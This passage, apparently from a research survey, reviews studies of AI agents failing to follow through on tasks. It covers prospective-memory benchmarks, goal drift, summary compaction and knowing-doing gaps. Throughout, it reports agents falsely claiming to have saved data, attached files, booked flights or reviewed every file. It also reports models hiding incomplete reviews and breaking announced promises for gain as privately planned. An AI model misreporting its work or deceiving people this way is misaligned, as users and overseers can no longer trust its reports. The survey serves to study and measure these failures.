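A false action claim is more damaging than an empty promise in one respect, because a user who hears "I'll save that" might check later, but a user who hears that the agent has saved it has no reason to. When Tang and colleagues gave the open-weight models a memory tool, 10.4% of replies contained a false action claim, typically that the agent had saved a preference it had never written to memory. Llama called the tool in 62.8% of its replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three called it in fewer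 than 20% and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%, apparently instead of calling the tool.

The same thing happens in longer tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email said the handbook was attached, but the agent's tool call contained no attachment. In another run, an agent working on a flight booking stopped checking the web page and described progress it had not observed. It then put two flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed" and said the booking was complete.

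A report can also be false when the agent has made the right kind of call. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change the developer was waiting for never arrived. A test that only checks for a call would miss this error. In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69.3%, overstated success.

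Some false reports begin when a tool fails without giving a clear error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of such cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that received an explicit error message reported it honestly. Many of these fabrications are therefore guesses about missing information, whereas an agent that claims to have saved a preference without calling the tool can see in its own log that it made no call.

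Agents also appear to make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. In domains where only the agent could act on the system, it claimed success in 44% to 52% of failed runs, compared with 3% in a domain where a simulated user could check the system's state. The domains differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a user who can check is an obvious obstacle to a false report.

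### Frontier agents that claim to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that frontier models still make false claims in long review tasks, despite GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record on reminders. They gave 12 models five jobs, such as auditing the 100 files of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Eight of the models were proprietary systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which ran in their developers' own command-line programs.

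The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent or a subagent it had delegated work to. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The material fit within the context window of every proprietary model, so a lack of space can't explain those models' results.

In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and in 19.6% it admitted this. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In a different task, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample".

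Smyth and colleagues count both the explicit claims and the silent runs as misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The explicit claims, which occurred in 35.9% of all runs, are the closer match to false action claims. The silent runs are less clear-cut. For example, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had opened only 136 of them. This was still a serious omission, because the prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews.

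The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41.0% of its incomplete runs and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 59.0%.

The researchers planted defects in the files to test whether this mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have reported, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were in the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. So the false claim does harm by removing the warning that would lead a user to look again, rather than by making the review itself worse.

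In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agents to use subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But users would still have been better off, because far fewer reviews were incomplete and misleading reports fell from about 46% to about 31% of all runs.

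The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reports and gave the same label on all eight repeats for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, so it was consistent but could still be wrong. The proof that an agent left a file unopened comes directly from the log and doesn't depend on the judge.

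Smyth and colleagues also set aside eight benchmark runs with open-weight models that produced no review, then ran them again and scored the second attempt. In most of these runs, the final message said that work was still under way, which is close to an empty commitment. Rerunning them is reasonable for a study of completed reports, but a user who received that message would have waited for a review that wasn't coming.

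Smyth and colleagues suspect the cause is that training rewards reports that look successful, since graders often can't distinguish a finished task from a claim that it is finished, but they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

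### Promises broken for gain

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six economic games where a player could gain by breaking a promise. In each game, the model saw what it and the other players had announced, then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

In one game, three fishermen share a lake. Each may catch up to five fish and keeps the catch, but if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced two fish and the others have announced four each. Keeping its word would bring the total to ten and collapse the lake, while catching one fish would save it. Shi and colleagues count catching one fish as a broken promise that benefits the whole group. The models took 72.9% of their chances to profit without harming the group, and 38.4%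 of their chances to profit at the group's expense.

These results show that models respond to incentives, but they are weaker evidence of dishonesty. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make the promises they broke. The models were also instructed to maximise their payout. In about half of the 20,428 broken promises, the model's explanation didn't mention the announcement. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the omission doesn't show whether the model had taken the promise into account.

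One of the published examples looks more like a knowing-doing gap than a calculated breach. Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish, then explained that catching more "would violate my promise" and concluded that zero was the best choice, but its recorded catch was five. The scoring may have caused this mismatch, because the researchers took the most common of five answers as the model's decision and the explanation may come from a different answer.

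*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of deliberately broken promises. Over ten rounds, the models wrote a private plan, made their own public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan, where the agent had written that it would announce one action and take another. In these cases the agent did what it had planned and only its announcement was false, so there was no gap between intention and action.

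The rate of broken promises also changed sharply with the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% in one where someone has to volunteer to take a lower reward. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, it broke all its promises in the first round and 6% in the second, after seeing the first round's results.

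No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment on reminders or completion reports, varying what the agent would gain from a false one. If Smyth and colleagues are right about training, such an experiment could still miss the incentive, since a model that learned to claim success because graders rewarded it might keep doing so with users who offer no reward.

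## Keeping a postponed task in view and noticing that it is due

An agent can make a promise, back it with the right tool call and still fail to keep it. While the developer's agent edits code, its promise to announce the end of the build is still in the prompt, but each new prompt ends with something else that needs a response, such as an error message or the contents of a file. Nothing in the loop prompts the agent to check on the build. To keep the promise, the agent has to notice that the build has ended, connect this with an instruction from much earlier, and add a messaging call to whatever it is doing.

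The cue may also be hidden until the agent looks for it, as a rival's progress was in the Civilization games, so an agent that rarely checks will miss cues. An agent that acts whenever a task might be due will miss fewer, but it will also act more often when nothing is due.

### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect prospective memory. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and must choose one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee, to move on. It also sees a menu of other actions that mixes its real tasks with decoys, and can select several or none.

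The week contains 81 scored tasks. Most depend on an event, such as a free slot appearing in an appointment portal, and the rest depend on the time of day. The scenes don't show the time, so the agent has to query a clock. Ten other channels, including email, a bank balance and a shipment tracker, are hidden in the same way, and 15 tasks each depend on one of them. Seven tasks are due on a later day than the one on which the agent hears about them. Eleven updates during the week cancel, reschedule or replace a task.

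Liu and Gabriel define the due set at step t as

D_t = {tasks that are still valid and whose condition is met at step t}

In one breakfast scene, the available actions include taking an antibiotic and finishing an intake form. Only the antibiotic is due at that point. The form is also a real task, but it isn't due until the portal posts it.

Scoring compares the due set with the actions that the agent selected. Over the whole week, TP is the number of due actions it selected, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of due actions it left out. The main score is

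Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose the agent selects both the antibiotic and the form at breakfast, which gives one correct action and one false alarm. Later, three tasks are due and it selects two of them, which adds two correct actions and one miss. Its Set-F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1), or 75%. An agent that never acted would score zero, and one that selected everything would lose most of its score to false alarms. A response that comes one step after the event counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

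The instructions allow the agent to act when unsure. This probably caused more false alarms, so the counts below might be lower for agents with more cautious instructions.

### What ledgers, heartbeats and extra agents changed

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The baseline was a single agent with no help. In another setup, the agent kept a ledger of up to five pending tasks and rewrote it at every step. A third let the agent switch on a heartbeat, a prompt every 30 or 60 simulated minutes that suggested channels to check. Two more setups forced the heartbeat on, each at one of those intervals.

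The hierarchical setup had three subagents, which watched for events, hidden changes and updates. The program ran every query they proposed, and a coordinating agent then chose the actions. The last two setups reused the query results but replaced the coordinator with a vote among the subagents.

| Setup | Mean Set-F1 | Cross-day tasks done | Updated tasks done | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
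| Baseline | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 | 106 |
| Ledger | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 | 130 |
| Forced heartbeat, 60 min | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 422 | 172 |
| Forced heartbeat, 30 min | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 | 203 |
| Hierarchical agents | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 17.9% | 38.9% | 655 | 1,661 |
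| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 16.1% | 23.6% | 279 | 1,661 |

False alarms and queries are totals for all eight models. The paper's abstract gives the top score as 65.1%, by a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the results tables that figure is the mean of the eight models with the optional heartbeat. GPT-5.4, the best agent, scored 79.1% in that setup.

The mean also makes the optional heartbeat look more useful than it was for most models. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, went from 42.0% to 71.9%, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. Excluding Qwen3-8B, the optional heartbeat raises the mean by about 1.5 points, from 62.6% to 64.1%, and the ledger has the highest mean, 65.0%. Each model went through the same week once per setup, so Qwen3-8B's result may be due to chance. The result is odd, since Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, scored 48.5% with the same heartbeat. GPT-5.3-Codex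 and Mistral Large did best with no scaffold at all.

The ledger produced the fewest false alarms, but agents with a ledger completed 21 of the 56 cross-day tasks, compared with 25 for the baseline agents. That difference is too small to rule out chance, though the ledger's design may also have contributed. Agents were instructed to keep the five most urgent items, so a task due in two days was an obvious candidate for deletion. They also had to record each task by its number on the menu, and the program reshuffled those numbers every day, so an entry from Monday could point to the wrong action on Tuesday.

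Forced heartbeats show the trade-off between misses and false alarms most clearly. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the eight models together completed 19 of the 120 tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock, compared with four for the baseline agents. But false alarms rose from 199 to 489, and the mean score fell. The heartbeat did not indicate which tasks were due, so the agents seem to have acted because they were prompted to check.

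Checking more often did not solve the problem either. The hierarchical agents averaged 2.6 queries per step, compared with about one every six steps for the baseline agents, yet they completed only six of the 120 hidden-channel tasks. They also did worse on tasks whose cue was visible in the scene. Agents evidently have trouble deciding both when to collect information and what to do with it.

No setup scored above 50% on cross-day or updated tasks. In one run with Qwen3-32B, an update had moved a task to 11:00, when a routine dose of medication was also due. The agent checked the clock at the right time and took the medication, but omitted the rescheduled task. In another run, GPT-5.4 performed an action that the scene called for but omitted one mentioned on an earlier day.

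Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a program with perfect knowledge could complete every task on time, so the misses aren't due to impossible tasks. But they report no human scores, and they didn't ask the agents which tasks remained. GPT-5.4 may have lost track of the earlier instruction, or it may have been able to repeat it on request but failed to recognise the cue.

### Recall on request and action without it

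Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, separated those two explanations by testing recall and action in the same conversations. In one scenario, a user mentions having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi. The conversation turns to other subjects, and later the user writes "I've arrived." A good assistant would now mention the cello. A matched test adds a direct question to the conversation, such as where the cello is. A model that answers correctly but gives no reminder can still recall the fact.

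The benchmark has 1,265 tasks and 440 direct questions, based on 488 scenarios. The researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand and used a language model to produce the rest. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained a suitable reminder.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to below 40% as conversations grew longer. Much of this drop came early, although Zhang and colleagues call it a "cognitive cliff". The 90% figure comes from conversations that contained little except the fact and the trigger. In the standard conversations, which average only 2,500 tokens, the rate was already down to 62.9%.

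The direct question is easier partly because it names the cello, which gives the model a word to look for. "I've arrived" mentions neither the cello nor the trunk. In one category of scenarios, where users state rules for themselves, the later message usually repeats words from the rule, and performance stayed near 90% even at 100,000 tokens. In three other categories, more than 94% of the paired messages shared no meaningful words, and performance fell sharply. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with connecting a cue to a fact stated in different words.

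In most of these scenarios, the user never asks for a reminder, so a model that fails to mention the cello has missed an implied need rather than broken a promise. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version closer to a promise, in which the user asked GPT-4.1 to warn them if they forgot. In scenarios like the one with the cello, this request raised the success rate from 57.4% to 100%.

GPT-4.1 followed even explicit requests less reliably in conditions that resemble an agent's normal work. Lengthening the conversations to 40,000 tokens reduced its success rate on these requests from 100% to 80.6%. In short conversations, adding an unrelated request to the message containing the cue reduced it to 60.2%. Both changes together reduced it to 40.7%. An agent in the middle of a coding job nearly always faces both conditions, because its history is long and every tool result gives it more work to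 do.

Stronger reasoning improved reminders but made false alarms common. In 289 tasks, the user had already dealt with the problem, for example by restoring a security setting, so the model should not have mentioned it.

| Model | Reminder given when due | Reminder given when due, with another request | No reminder when the problem was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
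| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

In the standard conversations, more reasoning made GPT-5.2 much better at giving reminders but hardly changed how often it gave unnecessary ones. This is hard to see in the overall accuracy score because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder. A model that always gave the relevant reminder, whether or not the user still needed it, would score 77.2% overall, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning.

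The harm from a false alarm depends on the action. An unnecessary reminder about a cello wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but an agent does real damage if it pays an invoice because it missed the news that someone had already paid it. TriggerBench tests only reminders in conversation, and a model might be more careful before making a payment.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether working on a hard problem makes a model less likely to carry out a postponed task. They placed one of 30 competition maths problems between the fact and its trigger, and kept Qwen3-235B's full reasoning in the conversation. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after solutions of around 3,000 tokens, but about 40% after solutions of around 50,000 tokens.

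Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder 47.1% of the time when it had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had not. The researchers conclude that failed attempts leave less capacity for other tasks, and they call the difference statistically robust. The published counts of 272 correct and 143 wrong solutions don't support that much confidence, because a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 19 points and so includes zero. The effect of length is much better established than any effect of failure.

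### Instructions that apply at the end of an answer

A model can fail to follow an instruction within a single answer. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a writing request with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a particular phrase. Mittal then added other work to the same prompt, from a trivia question to five maths problems. A program checked whether each answer followed the rule, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement.

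Without the extra work, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed the rules between 86% and 89% of the time. Adding work lowered compliance in every case, with drops ranging from 1.1 percentage points for Llama with a trivia question to 19.5 for o4-mini with five maths problems.

Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of the answer. When DeepSeek also had to solve a maths problem, its success at ending with the required phrase fell by 50 points. Compliance with bans on commas or certain words barely changed. A ban is like a standing rule because it applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase resembles a postponed task because it becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else. The study included only six examples of each type of rule, so the general pattern is more reliable than the 50-point figure.

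Mittal then moved the rule to the top of the prompt under a capitalised heading and added a closing reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to 90–100%. He attributes the recovery to the rule's greater prominence, but the new prompt also removed the original writing request, such as composing an essay. The models wrote shorter answers, averaging 317 tokens instead of 624 when the extra work was one maths problem. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the lighter workload.

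A separate experiment gives a fairer estimate of the reminder's effect. Mittal combined up to five rules in one prompt and varied only whether the closing reminder was present. The reminder improved compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but reduced it in some conditions. These figures are rough, with only ten prompts per condition, but they suggest that a general reminder helps much less than the first experiment implied.

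The same experiment shows that obligations interfere with each other. With three maths problems to solve, o4-mini followed a single rule 97.1% of the time but all five rules only 32.5% of the time. If it had followed each of the five as reliably as the single one, and independently of the others, it would have followed all five about 86% of the time. Differences between the rules could explain part of the shortfall, but an agent with several pending obligations may well neglect more of them than its performance on one would suggest.

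### Holdings that the agent was supposed to sell

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) includes trading experiments in which an obligation falls due after a long period of different work. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. The agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its goal is to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It is instructed to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then to switch to low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it has bought. It has to use a tool to check the fund's size, so the cue to switch is hidden, as in PM-Bench.

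The researchers measured two kinds of drift after the switch. An agent drifts through actions if it puts new money into the wrong stocks or leaves the money uninvested. It drifts through inaction if it keeps the old stocks:

GD_inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

Here, ψ_e is the share of the evaluated agent's portfolio in high-emission stocks at the end of the run, and ψ_b is the corresponding share for an agent that pursued low emissions from the start. Negative results count as zero. If the evaluated agent ends with 60% of its portfolio in these stocks and the comparison agent with 10%, drift through inaction is 0.5.

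Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and varied the length of the profit phase from 2 to 64 steps (about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens). Drift increased with the length of the phase, and drift through inaction was consistently greater than drift through actions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money almost perfectly when nobody pressed it to keep pursuing profit, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the profit phase lasted.

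Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable, with no drift through actions in any of its 240 runs. But its drift through inaction reached 0.72 after the longest profit phase, when simulated emails and news articles also encouraged it to keep pursuing profit. The researchers asked the agent to state its goal at the end of every run, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave the right one. Its purchases matched that goal, but in the hardest condition it still held most of its money in stocks it should have sold. Arike and colleagues take its correct answers as evidence that its stated goals match its behaviour, but the unsold stocks are a knowing-doing gap that consists entirely of inaction.

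To test whether the link with length arose simply because the instruction became too distant, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell persisted. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue whatever pattern fills their history, but describe this evidence as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

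When the researchers erased the history at the end of the profit phase but kept the portfolio and the instructions, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. The agents could therefore handle a large portfolio of old stocks when they weren't looking at a long record of buying them. This fits the results from TriggerBench, where the text between a fact and its cue was real conversation rather than a repeated token. The agent's activity in the meantime seems to matter more than distance alone.

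Later models resist this pressure much better, but they still have trouble undoing earlier work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents had the same goal throughout and only the emails and news articles pushed against it, they showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, had failed to make the required switch from low-emission stocks back to profitable ones.

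After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but didn't sell the old stocks. One explanation is that agents act on the current decision, such as how to spend this quarter's budget, and nothing in that step draws attention to earlier holdings. The rankings of individual models are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

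Unclear instructions contributed to the failure in at least one case. In another takeover test, GPT-5-mini went from partial to perfect compliance when the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Other models improved only slightly or not at all, so ambiguity can't be the main explanation for most of them.

### Obligations lost and added in summaries

In the studies above, the instruction usually remained in the conversation. But agents that work for hours often lose the original wording when the loop summarises older messages, which developers call compaction. The agent may then be unable to repeat the obligation even when asked.

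*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked what summaries omit. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. An agent might still follow a missing rule, since it might never try to copy the original anyway, but it can no longer check its behaviour against that rule.

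Compaction had little effect on most agents' performance. Changing how often it happened made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover their progress by rereading the files they have written, while a rule from the user may exist only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores the finished program will therefore miss much of the information lost in compaction.

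The same pattern appeared in records of real coding sessions. Summaries omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A promise to report back when a build finishes is more like these instructions, because it doesn't appear in the code. But the researchers didn't measure promises separately, so this is an inference.

Salle and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that about 17% of instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction. Most of the models in that study were open-weight, and the researchers simulated compaction by cutting the history off at 100,000 tokens, so the rate may not apply to current commercial agents.

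How much an agent loses also depends on what the loop keeps outside the summary. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the summary replaced everything, including the user's original request. The loop in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, keeps the original request word for word, along with the latest action and its result. It also prompts the model to cover "what remains to be done" in the summary. Keeping the original request preserves any rules it contains, but a promise the agent made halfway through still survives only if the model includes it in the summary.

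Asking for next steps can also introduce invented tasks into a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that 67.7% of the pending work listed by a widely used program for writing structured summaries had no source in the output of the agent's tools or environment. Some of these entries were plans that the summarising model had made up. After compaction, the agent could not tell them from established facts. The researchers traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary.

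A sensible plan often has no source in a tool's output, so the 67.7% is not the share of entries that were wrong. The danger is that a summary can make an optional plan look like an instruction. The 29 cases all come from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents carried out similar entries without harm.

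## Correct diagnoses followed by the wrong action or none

Forgetting explains only some missed acts. A model can also work out what to do and then do something else in the same output, with no other task in between. The simplest evidence comes from gambling tasks called bandits, because the right choice can follow from arithmetic the model has just done.

### Computing the best option and choosing another

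The options in a bandit are called arms. If a player always picks the arm with the best record so far, they may miss a better one that they have hardly tried. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payout. In its standard form, the value of arm i is

UCB_i = m_i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

where m_i is the arm's average payout so far, n_i is the number of times the player has chosen it, and t is the total number of choices. The player takes the arm with the highest value. The bonus shrinks as the player learns more about an arm. An arm that the player has never tried has an unlimited bonus, so it comes first.

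Suppose a player has pressed a red button six times and a blue one twice, but has never pressed the green one. The player then presses green and receives a reward of 0.3.

| Arm | Average payout | UCB value after eight presses | UCB value after nine presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (six presses) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Blue (two presses) | 0.4 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Green (none, then one) | unknown, then 0.3 | unlimited | 2.40 |

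The rule picks green both times, although green has the lowest average once the player has tried it.

For *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, calculate the value of every arm and then choose one. The model played 64 games of 50 choices each. In the April 2025 version of the paper, 87% of the calculations identified the right arm. After a correct calculation, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time and made what the researchers call a greedy choice 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

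A greedy choice here means the arm with the highest UCB value among those the model has already tried. In the example, that would be blue after eight presses. A greedy choice can therefore differ from the correct one only if the model has never tried the correct arm. So the result shows that the model tended to avoid untried arms, even when it had calculated that one of them had the highest value. It doesn't show that the model ignored its calculations in general.

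Another experiment in the paper supports this narrower reading. When the models had to try every arm once at the start, Gemma 2 27B came close to the performance of the UCB rule. Formatting errors probably do not explain the greedy choices, because the program picked an arm at random when it found no valid choice in the output, and random picks would not favour the best arm already tried.

The earlier observations in games also come from models released in 2024 or earlier. BALROG, Paglieri and colleagues' set of games, dates from November 2024. Ruoss and colleagues reported in the same year that frontier models barely beat a random opponent at tic-tac-toe. The bandit test is stronger evidence of a gap, because a model can lose a game simply because its strategy is poor.

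### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its reasoning, chose an arm and received a reward, and training made outputs with higher rewards than usual more likely. They trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for 30,000 updates.

After training, both models came closer to the reward of a player who always chose the best arm. In games with ten arms, the 2B model tried only 40% of the arms before training, and training raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for trying a new arm raised the share further, to about 70%.

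Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to repeat the most common choice in its history. When the history contained few repetitions, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when there were many. Arike and colleagues suspected a similar tendency in their trading agents.

The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the two other models, and their main results after training concern payouts and exploration. A model could improve on both because it calculates better or explores more by habit, without following its own calculations more often.

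*PaperGuide*, a January 2026 preprint, comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then carrying it out with tool calls. They gave a three-arm version of the UCB test to their trained 7B model and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. When their reasoning was correct, the trained model chose the right arm 50.3% of the time and the original 41.6%.

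Those percentages cover only a small part of the test, because the main problem for both models was that they usually didn't know the answer. The trained model reasoned correctly at 16.5% of steps, or about 530 of 3,200 choices, and the original at 13.7%, or about 440. If every choice were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 15 percentage points. Choices within one game are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A player who picked among three arms at random would be right a third of the time.

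The training method also gives little reason to expect better follow-through. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a plan depended on whether the final answer was correct and on the probability the model assigned to the plan's wording. It did not depend on whether the tool calls matched the plan, although the models had earlier been trained on examples where they matched. On its intended task, the trained agent needed 31.3% fewer steps than one with ordinary fine-tuning and was slightly more accurate. The authors interpret this as a smaller gap between knowing and doing, but an agent that had learned to stop searching sooner would also take fewer steps.

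### A stock-ordering task with a fair yardstick

These bandit results come from 2024 models that are far weaker than current agents, and few real decisions come with a formula. When an agent gets a bad outcome in a realistic task, a researcher has to find out whether it misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a benchmark to separate these two failures.

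The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Customers want about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15, arrives the following week and carries at most 20 units. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, so ordering too little or too much raises the total cost.

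Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches at random between normal and stressed conditions. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth, and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and canal traffic drops as far in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent must write a rationale for every weekly decision, which gives the researchers 26 statements of what it believed.

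A number called a seed determines all the random events in advance, and the agent's orders don't affect them, so the researchers can test different agents on identical events. They selected 50 seeds. Twelve contain short, separate disruptions, 23 contain three or more disruptions at once, and 15 contain port congestion that lasts several weeks and overlaps with a rise in demand.

Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two programs. The simpler one ignores all the symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to a fixed target:

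S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly demand (20 units), σ is its usual variation (4 units), L is the number of weeks the stock has to cover (4), and z is a safety factor (1.67). The target is therefore 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × 2, or about 93 units.

The stronger program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost from a short list. Because it receives the same weekly report as the agent, it offers a fairer comparison than a program that can read the hidden conditions directly, which would beat an agent partly because it had more information. Its one remaining advantage is that it has the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, whereas the agent has only a description in words.

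The skill score places the agent's cost between those of the two programs:

skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_orc)

C_base is the cost of the simpler program, C_orc is the average cost of the stronger one over 20 runs, and C_agent is what the agent spent. On one seed, C_base was $9,101, C_orc was $6,932, and C_agent was $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Its skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26, so it captured about a quarter of the savings available from reading the symptoms. An agent that spends more than the simpler program gets a negative score.

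### Similar diagnoses and very different costs

Four models each ran every seed once, and the runs finished in July 2026. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, read every rationale and recorded which factors the agent described as a current problem.

| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay in weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
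| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most disruptions, usually in the week they began, yet their costs differed widely. The two models with the lowest mean skill named the disruptions slightly sooner than the others. Deb and Krishnan conclude that current agents fail mainly by not taking the costly action that a correct belief calls for.

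DeepSeek's mean score understates its typical performance. It beat the simpler program on more than half of the seeds and its median score is positive, so a minority of very low-scoring runs must have pulled the mean below zero. Grok is a clearer example of an agent that would usually have done better by ignoring the symptoms.

The diagnoses may also be less complete than they appear in the table. An agent gets credit for naming "demand" whether it thinks demand is rising or falling, and for naming "port" whether it expects a delay of one week or eight. These details determine how much to order. Port congestion has an 85% chance of continuing from one week to the next, up to a limit. The stronger program has that figure and the agents don't, so part of the agents' shortfall could come from their not knowing how long a disruption would last.

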